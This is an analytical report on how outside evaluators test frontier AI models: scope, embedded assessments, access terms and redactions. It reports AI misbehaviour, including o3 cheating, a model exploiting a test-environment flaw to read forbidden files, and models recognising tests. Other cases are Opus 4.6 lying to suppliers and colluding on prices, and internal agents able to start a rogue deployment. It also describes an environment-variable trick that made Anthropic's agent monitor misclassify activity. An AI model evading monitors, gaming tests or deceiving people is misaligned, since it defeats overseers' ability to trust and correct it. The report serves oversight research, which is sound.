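METR itself chose most of the exclusions in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. It concentrated on two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can survive and acquire resources outside human control. It did not assess alignment, misuse, persuasion, the effects of widespread use in society, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR didn't give a separate reason for each exclusion. Most of these topics fall outside the two dangers it chose, and other evaluators have more relevant expertise in weapons.

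METR did explain why it chose to leave out sabotage inside the company. It had assessed this risk for GPT-5 and reviewed Anthropic's report on it, but the more it worked on the subject, the harder it became to decide which kinds of sabotage an assessment should cover. It also thought that a convincing assessment might require much deeper engagement with the developer, including more access.

Five months later, Souly and colleagues published their method for testing whether models sabotage safety research, which makes this one kind of sabotage easier to test for. But its simulated scenarios can't show whether OpenAI's staff and monitoring would catch a real attempt, so an evaluator would still need access to the company.

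Excluding sabotage matters more for METR's conclusion than excluding persuasion. METR reasoned that if AI systems lack the abilities behind the two dangers it studied, the overall risk of an AI takeover is probably low. But it acknowledged that AI might contribute to a takeover without those abilities, particularly by sabotaging work at AI companies. METR did examine whether the model might have tampered with the evidence for the evaluation, but that is a small part of the sabotage problem. Its finding of very low takeover risk is therefore less well supported than its findings about the two dangers.

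It is harder to tell who set the limits of the Claude Opus 5.5 assessment. METR worked under an agreement for AI R&D assessment, so the domain was settled in advance. One of METR's two questions was partly about the company, because it asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated AI R&D at Anthropic during the model's development. METR went on to assess acceleration across Anthropic in October. METR doesn't say who proposed leaving out Anthropic's thresholds and the model's alignment. Anthropic may have wanted a narrow assessment, or METR may have asked for this scope, since it had studied AI R&D for years.

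The remedy for an exclusion depends on who or what caused it. If the developer refused, the evaluator can ask again or report the refusal. If the evaluator chose to leave something out, the developer can invite another organisation with the right expertise. If no good method exists, a new contract won't help until someone has done the research to develop one.

Even when an evaluation covers a domain, its choice of threshold can also exclude some dangers. The first danger METR considered in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report was a tenfold increase in researchers' speed, while Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress. These are different quantities, but the gap between them is large. If AI made researchers five times as fast and that doubled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not METR's. An evaluator that reports "no dangerous acceleration" needs to state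 the threshold it used.

### How open-ended is open-ended testing?

OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as "open-ended testing where outside teams apply their own methods". Each team is supposed to arrive at a claim about a particular capability.

The description fits METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max quite well. METR used its own tasks and chose which dangers to study and what to leave out. The description also fits parts of the o3 evaluation. METR's job was to measure autonomy, but it also noticed and reported that o3 cheated, which has more to do with a model's inclinations than its abilities. If OpenAI had asked METR to run a fixed list of tests and send back the scores, METR might have had no reason to look for cheating.

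A team that is free to choose its methods may still not get to choose its subject. OpenAI's wording refers to a particular capability, and OpenAI says in its account of GPT-5 that it coordinated the set of outside assessments. The company decides whom to invite, and most evaluators specialise. If it invites three hacking specialists and nobody who studies AI R&D, the overall coverage will have a gap even if each of them can work freely. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published cover publication and confidentiality. They don't mention a right for evaluators to widen the scope, though the full contracts may.

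OpenAI's description doesn't apply to the Opus 5.5 agreement, which was with Anthropic, but the arrangement was similar. The domain was fixed, and METR used its own judgement within it. These teams do work in an open-ended way, but the term is misleading when applied to what they cover together.

### Narrow scopes and the gaps between them

There are good reasons to keep each evaluation narrow. Testing whether a model can help with virology takes different experts from testing whether it can break into a network, and few organisations employ both. An evaluator with ten days also has time to test only one subject properly. METR was mainly estimating one quantity for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it had time to check whether broken tasks, cheating or a poor scaffold had distorted its results.

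Narrow scopes also make it easier to compare models. METR has measured time horizons in much the same way for many models, so it could tell that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only a modest improvement over GPT-5. A broad evaluation that changed with each model would not have allowed this comparison.

Areas between the evaluators' scopes may be no one's responsibility. With Mythos 5.1, METR covered AI research, other testers covered safeguards and prompt injection, and alignment was left to Anthropic. Each evaluator could reasonably say that alignment wasn't its job. Only the developer knows in advance what every evaluator is doing, so it is best placed to notice the gap, but it also has the least interest in drawing attention to it.

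Outside testing may also reassure readers about areas that the outside evaluators never tested. On its launch page for Opus 5.5, Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators but does not say what either tested. In the next sentence, it reports that the model did better than any other on Anthropic's own alignment audit. Although both statements can be true, a reader could easily conclude that METR had confirmed the alignment result. Anthropic is more careful in the system card's summary, where it mentions outside testing directly after its finding on AI R&D.

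It would help if developers published a coverage table with each model, so that readers could see what was not tested, and if evaluators stated their scope precisely enough that nobody could exaggerate it. Broadening every evaluation would be a worse solution, because it would sacrifice the depth that makes outside testing worthwhile.

### Writing a scope statement

An evaluator should draft the scope statement before testing begins and revise it before publication. The draft gives the evaluator and the developer something definite to negotiate over, and comparing it with the final version shows what changed.

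1. **Write the main question so that the answer could be no.** "AI R&D" is a subject. "Would using this model now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at the company?" is a question, and it is better still with a figure for "dramatically".
2. **Specify what kind of test it is.** Say whether it covers ability, inclination or safeguards, whether it covers the model alone or also the company's controls, and whether it concerns public release, internal use or both.
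3. **Look for exclusions that readers won't expect.** Useful places to check are the developer's own risk thresholds, the evaluator's previous reports and the other evaluators' scopes. METR's readers might have expected it to cover sabotage because it had done so for GPT-5.
4. **Give a reason for each important exclusion and say who decided it.** If there were several causes, list them all. "Out of scope" is not a reason.
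5. **Say who else is testing the excluded area.** The evaluator can ask the developer for this. If the developer won't say, or nobody is testing it, the statement should record that.
6. **Explain how the exclusions limit the conclusion.** An evaluator that has not tested inclination can report that a model lacks an ability, but should not call the model safe on other grounds.
7. **Leave room for surprises.** The agreement should let the evaluator report serious problems outside the main question. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1, for example, saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.
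8. **Agree on one sentence that the developer will use in summaries.** It should name the domain and the most important exclusion, since many people will read nothing else.

For a hypothetical evaluation of AI research ability, the result might look like this:

> The evaluator tested whether the final checkpoint can complete AI research projects that would take a skilled person a week, without human help. It used its own tasks and scaffold, with refusals removed. It did not test whether the model would sabotage such projects, because it has no method it trusts for this, and it knows of no other outside body testing it. It also did not test whether the developer would detect sabotage, because the developer declined its request for access to the monitoring system. It did not test hacking because it lacks the expertise, and another organisation is doing so. The findings therefore concern research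 ability only. Because sabotage and its detection were not tested, the findings do not support a claim that the model is safe to use inside the company. Summaries can use this sentence: "An outside evaluator tested the model's ability to do AI research but did not assess its alignment or the company's internal controls."

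## Testing during development instead of just before release

Even a long testing window can't fill every gap in a scope statement. To judge whether a developer would notice sabotage by its own AI agents, an evaluator has to see the company's monitoring at work, which isn't possible with access only to a finished model. Periodic and embedded assessments can make it possible. In a periodic assessment, an outside organisation reviews a company's models and practices at intervals, whether or not the company is about to release anything. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months.

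*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors who already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Periodic and embedded assessments can overlap. The paper recommends that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

### METR's pilot with four companies

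METR tried a periodic assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote each company a private report, asked what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

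METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, its term for agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

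Testing each company's latest public model would have answered only part of this question, since opportunity depends on how well a company watches its agents. Some of METR's evidence came from inside Anthropic, where one METR employee spent three weeks in March trying to defeat part of the company's agent monitoring. One flaw METR found, according to Charnock and colleagues, was that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

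METR had more editorial freedom than in earlier evaluations, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the companies removed some supporting details without any note in the report.

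A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and dropped out. This option also gave the companies leverage, since an evaluator who argued too hard over one redaction could lose everything that company had contributed.

METR admits that its need for strong working relationships influenced the pilot. This was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

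METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weakly supported claim is normal good practice. But given the admission, METR not criticising a company on some point is only weak evidence that the company did well on it, and the lack of a ranking doesn't mean the four companies were equally safe.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Interest in embedded work grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their access was limited even though they worked in OpenAI's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

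In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He said they would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access.

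Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it with an ordinary test before release.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work. The team has six people and uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives more of the terms. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with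 colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. The other three agreements are closer to outside assessment, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

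| Arrangement | Time | Models | Access | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Finished models and training | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Risks, incidents and practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice |
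| METR at OpenAI | One training run in the first phase | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI may have missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

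### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them and the four partners are credible. But Mowshowitz argues that they fall short of the promise Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the Accord plausible, but sees the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

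The terms support this criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk to employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

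OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

Ahmad's answer is reasonable if everyone already knows which claims to check. OpenAI gives each assessor the resources its evaluation needs, and most employees can't see everything either. Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest limiting evaluators to what relevant internal staff can see. But an alignment researcher at OpenAI can presumably read a discussion in Slack or ask a colleague what is going wrong without justifying it first. Assessors can't do this under the pilot terms, so they lose a good way to learn about problems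 they hadn't thought to ask about.

### What happens to time, version, access and scope

Time changes the most, because embedded evaluators don't have to finish before a launch. Even the shortest pilot above is longer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, though holidays will take up some of Transluce's six weeks. The developer still decides when the evaluators start and whether to extend their work. It may also want time to fix what they find before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for this.

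Evaluators can also test a model during training instead of waiting for the final checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Testing only the last checkpoint could have found the high figure, but not the rise. Apollo and METR can look for such changes at OpenAI, although OpenAI selects the checkpoints for Apollo, and METR's first phase covers a single run.

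Transluce faces a tighter restriction. It can test at least one internal-only model, which release tests never cover, but it can't publish results about any such model. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but the public would have no way to tell whether the committee had ignored a warning.

An evaluator's access depends largely on what happens when it needs something the agreement didn't provide. Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Charnock and colleagues propose instead that evaluators receive whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

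Developers keep the most control over scope. Almost two months before it announced the agreements, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess. Within the training run it is assessing, METR can set its own priorities, design its own searches and change course when it finds something odd. This gives METR more freedom than a fixed list of tests would, but it can't follow a problem into another run unless OpenAI agrees. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks broader because it covers risks, incidents and company practices in general.

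Developers can also decline to continue these arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January that evaluators depended on companies' goodwill, and none of the arrangements removes that dependence. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties, and also that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

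Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But an evaluator without formal power can still find out something the company would rather not publicise, as METR did seven weeks after Gyges wrote.

### The test case: how fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working on the assessment inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

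The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 this number had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

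Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as another central conclusion that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

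An evaluator could have estimated part of the trend from public models, but would have needed inside information to find its cause, because hiring more people or buying more computing power might also have sped up Anthropic's progress. Even with that information, METR called its 80% estimate substantially uncertain.

Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly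 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. A tester with ten days and API access could not have made that comparison.

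The public still can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

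Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same and spread the acceleration that METR was worried about. But readers can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR, which saw it and had less to gain than the developer from a reassuring answer. Another expert who read the same evidence might disagree with METR, and nobody outside can find out without similar access.

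When METR did this work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. The newer terms, announced in October, limit redactions to categories set in advance. Those terms might have kept some of the evidence from being redacted, but probably not all of it, because one of the categories is information about model architectures, and that could be the information that would help a competitor.

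### Apollo's principles for embedded work

Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators in September, seven weeks before its OpenAI pilot. It wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's, partly because models can recognise tests. For the same reason, the pilot also looks at how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them for real work.

The pilot will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion means a model undermining its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. A model could pass the tests by recognising them, so the first and third claims are useful checks on the second.

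Apollo Research also considers OpenAI's agreement to "meta-transparency", Apollo's term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, an essential part of the pilot. Apollo's two public reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

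What Apollo learns in conversation is harder to publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a weekend. Apollo can't report this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip or misunderstandings, but it may also mean that Apollo can rarely cite its most useful source of leads.

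The pilot meets Apollo's demands for openness better than its demand for access. Six people will work inside OpenAI under what Apollo describes as "scoped rules of access", which is less than the employee-equivalent access it called for in September. Apollo has the right to describe these limits, which will let readers judge how much it lost by accepting them.

### Choosing between a release test and an embedded assessment

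Whether to test during development or just before release depends on the evidence needed. If the model's outputs can answer the question, a release test is usually enough. Charnock and colleagues note that testing the final checkpoint typically requires only API access. If the answer depends on training records, monitoring or how staff use the model, the evaluator needs to work inside the company.

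| Question | Suitable assessment | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much could this model help someone make a biological weapon? | Release test | Answers from a helpful-only version |
| Can users get past the product's safeguards? | Release test | Attacks on the version and settings that users will get |
| Would the company catch an agent sabotaging its research? | Embedded | Live monitors, alerts and records of how staff responded |
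| Did training reward the model for hiding its reasoning? | Embedded, during training | Checkpoints, reward settings and training transcripts |
| Is AI speeding up the company's research? | Periodic, with inside access | Trends in results, staff, computing power and AI use |
| Does the model behave well only when it recognises a test? | Both | Comparison of test results with real internal use |

An embedded assessment takes a lot of the evaluator's staff time. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, which would cover roughly 24 release tests if each takes two people two weeks. Few organisations have people qualified for either job, so it would be wasteful to embed a team to answer a question that evaluators could answer through an API.

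Release tests are also easier to repeat. The same tasks can run on one company's model in March and another's in June, while an embedded team's findings depend on which documents it saw and whom it met. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Periodic assessments can make companies easier to compare if each one answers the same questions, as METR tried to arrange in its pilot, but the evaluator has to be willing to publish the comparison.

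An embedded assessment may also finish too late to inform a particular decision. METR had staff embedded at Anthropic during its ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The ten-day evaluation produced a summary in time for the system card on 22 September, but METR didn't publish the deeper embedded assessment until 5 November, more than six weeks after the model's release. A developer that wants embedded findings to influence a launch has to agree on an interim report before the launch date, or let the evaluators raise an urgent problem with someone who can delay the launch.

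## What an evaluator can do when the terms are too tight

An evaluator may discover only after starting work that the terms won't let it answer the main question. It can then ask for better terms, narrow its claim, publish with the limits stated, finish the tests after release, or decline to give an assessment. Trying these roughly in that order makes sense, because the last two leave the developer without the evaluator's findings when it decides whether to release the model.

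### Asking for better terms

A request works best if the evaluator ties it to a conclusion. A developer can easily turn down "we need more access", but it has more reason to agree if the evaluator explains that without the chain of thought it can't tell whether the model underperformed on purpose, and that the published report will mention this gap. Some requests, such as identifying a checkpoint or answering a question in writing, take someone a few minutes or hours, whereas five more days of testing may delay a launch.

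The best time to ask for looser terms is before signing, when the evaluator has committed little and can still walk away. Later requests use up testing time and some of the goodwill the evaluator may need to be invited again. The public loses nothing when an evaluator asks, unless the developer withdraws the invitation. The public may also learn something from a refusal if the evaluator is free to publish it, as Transluce is in its pilot at OpenAI.

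### Narrowing the claim

If the developer won't change the terms, the evaluator can try to answer a smaller question. INESIA, the French government's AI evaluation institute, recommends that evaluators with limited time or access first work out what matters for the decision at hand, according to a summary by UK AISI.

In early 2026, UK AISI had three working days to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, and concentrated on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research inside a company. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that UK AISI found no sabotage on its set of tasks. UK AISI also explained how that result could mislead. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it, or might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. UK AISI added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had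 not tested for other kinds of misalignment risk.

A claim like this is easy to defend, but the evaluator gives up the broader question, and the public may be left without an answer to it. For example, UK AISI's result gives little indication of whether Opus 4.6 would deceive a customer. The evaluator also relies on others to repeat the claim accurately, and a busy reader could easily shorten it to "the government found the model safe".

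### Publishing with stated limits

If an evaluator can't narrow its claim any further without making it useless, but its evidence is still worth having, it can publish the evidence and explain the weaknesses. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views on the difficult scientific questions and have to trust only that the evaluators aren't lying. This would also help readers judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly ones.

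Cotra accepts that no evaluator can publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on its methods, but METR did not share its prompts or code.

An evaluator that publishes weak evidence puts its reputation behind it, and the public may hear the result without the caveats. Adding caveats is therefore a poor way to make up for a result that the evaluator doesn't believe. METR handled this well with GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its time horizon estimates so that readers could see the problem, but stated that none was a robust measurement.

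### Finishing the tests after release

Once the model is public, an evaluator can test it without a deadline, and the findings can still lead the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. But the evaluator may no longer have the helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought, and its staff may be needed for the next model. The public will also be using the model before the evaluator has finished testing it.

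Some outside scrutiny of Opus 4.6 came after its release on 5 February 2026. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk a few days later. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of that report and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the launch. By then METR had also reviewed a revised version, and it promised another update if changes to the final public text affected its opinion. The review came too late to affect the launch, but it gave the public an outside opinion on Anthropic's full argument.

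An evaluator that plans to finish later should agree on a date and on continued access before the model is released. Otherwise the developer has little reason to help once the launch is over.

### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research declined. According to Anthropic, Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. There were eight working days from that Monday until the day before the launch. Anthropic doesn't say when Apollo had to finish, but miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated it had less time than the dates suggest.

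In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have been a response to the test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. According to the summary in the system card, which Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

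UK AISI tested the same model for only three days but did report a result, perhaps partly because its scenarios prompted fewer remarks about testing. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions, compared with about 11% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But it was better than either older model at recognising tests, choosing correctly 80% of the time when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation. UK AISI made a narrow claim and listed the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation, while Apollo judged that it could claim almost nothing because of the same problem.

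Anthropic's own experiments suggest that Apollo was right to worry, at least about some kinds of behaviour. Its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with being tested. With one of these suppressed, the model misbehaved moderately more often in automated audits, mainly by cooperating with misuse and harmful instructions. In three tests of more serious misconduct, including blackmail and research sabotage, its rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic notes that the increase may have another explanation, because suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse.

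Apollo's difficulty therefore came partly from the limits of existing methods. With more time, it could have developed new experiments, but nobody knew whether they would work. Access to the model's internals might also have helped, since an outside evaluator can't repeat Anthropic's experiment through an ordinary API.

By declining, Apollo prevented anyone from fairly citing its preliminary tests as a pass. But it also meant that Apollo's staff time produced no finding, and that the public lost a second outside opinion on the model's alignment before release.

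### How to read a missing assessment

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for treating Apollo's lack of results as a procedural footnote rather than as "a flashing alarm". The criticism is fair as a warning about the tests, because a leading evaluator could not get useful evidence from a model that Anthropic was about to release. But a well-behaved model that recognises tests could have produced the same result as a badly behaved one, so the result should not be taken as a warning about the model's intentions.

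A reader should therefore not count Apollo's work as evidence, and should consider what remains. For Opus 4.6, that was mainly Anthropic's own testing and UK AISI's narrow result. Andon Labs also provided some evidence, though it was mainly measuring how well the model could run a simulated vending machine business. Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers, tried to coordinate prices with competitors, and promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it. Its instructions were to do what it took to maximise profits, so this was hardly ordinary use, but the behaviour is a good reason not to treat Apollo's silence as reassuring.

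Some missing results come with no explanation. Anthropic writes in the same system card that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 for a week on biology questions related to national security, but gives no separate findings. The findings may be classified, or they may have informed Anthropic's overall judgement without appearing in the text. Readers can't tell why they are missing, so they shouldn't count the test as a pass.

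An evaluator that declined before the developer mentioned it anywhere is even harder to notice. Readers can compare a system card with the previous model's and see that an organisation which tested the older model is missing, but they can't tell whether it was too busy, wasn't invited or rejected the terms. An evaluator can spare them this guesswork by securing the right to announce that it declined and why.

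### Who controls the wording

An evaluator can use that right only if its contract allows it. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work in research and academic publications if the use is non-commercial, they get written permission before disclosing any confidential information, and OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing before publication.

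In that excerpt, confidential information includes the outputs of non-public models and anything the evaluator discovered by using them. A version counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date. Results from the final checkpoint can therefore stop being confidential on this ground once OpenAI releases it, while results from an early checkpoint that is never released stay confidential. An evaluator who agrees to test an early version may give up some freedom to publish as well as some accuracy.

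Another excerpt makes the evaluator's work and the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need permission even to explain why it couldn't publish something. A further excerpt, whose different vocabulary suggests that it comes from another contract, is less restrictive. It lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also lets researchers include results from publicly released versions in non-commercial publications without OpenAI's approval.

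OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy, which are both sensible reasons. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks of intellectual property, and values arrangements that let developers share technical details in confidence. Without this protection, developers would probably share less. An evaluator who works with an unfamiliar system for ten days can also make mistakes that the developer's staff would spot immediately.

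A developer can correct errors by sending comments, which the evaluator is free to reject, and can protect secrets with a right to redact specific kinds of information. It doesn't need a general right of approval for either purpose. METR's pilot with four companies worked roughly like this.

METR attaches a note on independence to its evaluations of OpenAI's models. In the note for GPT-5.6 Sol, it warns that OpenAI could block some conclusions, but says the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone.

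Readers have to take METR's word for this, but some evidence supports it. OpenAI approved the note even though it draws attention to OpenAI's own power. METR's staff have also described earlier redactions. Sato explained on LessWrong that the report on GPT-5 omitted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about the interim report, and details of OpenAI's written assurances, including their exact wording. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions, but readers couldn't check exactly what OpenAI had promised.

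Anthropic's unused veto over the October 2026 review of its misalignment analysis was even broader, since it covered the whole text. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions. The review was limited more by relying solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers could judge whether the company's argument made sense but couldn't check it against other internal evidence. They call the review relatively lightweight, and expect different terms in future because they had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced deeper access for evaluators.

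For its November review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR had better terms and much more information. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. Yet in the main assessment published alongside that review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The October reviewers saw much less that Anthropic might want to keep secret. A contract's wording is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer will remove, and a review may have no redactions because the reviewers saw very little.

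### How auditors handle a client's limits

Financial auditors have formal rules for what to do when a client restricts their work. Two of the International Standards on Auditing, ISA 210 and ISA 705, cover most of the choices described above. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent for an AI evaluator.

| Situation | What the auditor has to do | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
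| Before signing, the client insists on a limit so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion | Refuse to accept the work as an audit, unless the law requires it (ISA 210) | Reject the terms, or accept the work under a more modest name |
| The client imposes a serious limit after the work has begun | Ask management to remove it, then raise it with the board and look for other ways to get the evidence (ISA 705) | Ask for better terms |
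| The missing evidence could hide an important error, but only in a contained part of the accounts | Qualify the opinion, so that it covers everything except that part (ISA 705) | Narrow the claim and state the limit |
| The missing evidence could hide important errors throughout the accounts | Withdraw if possible, or else disclaim an opinion (ISA 705) | Decline to give an assessment |

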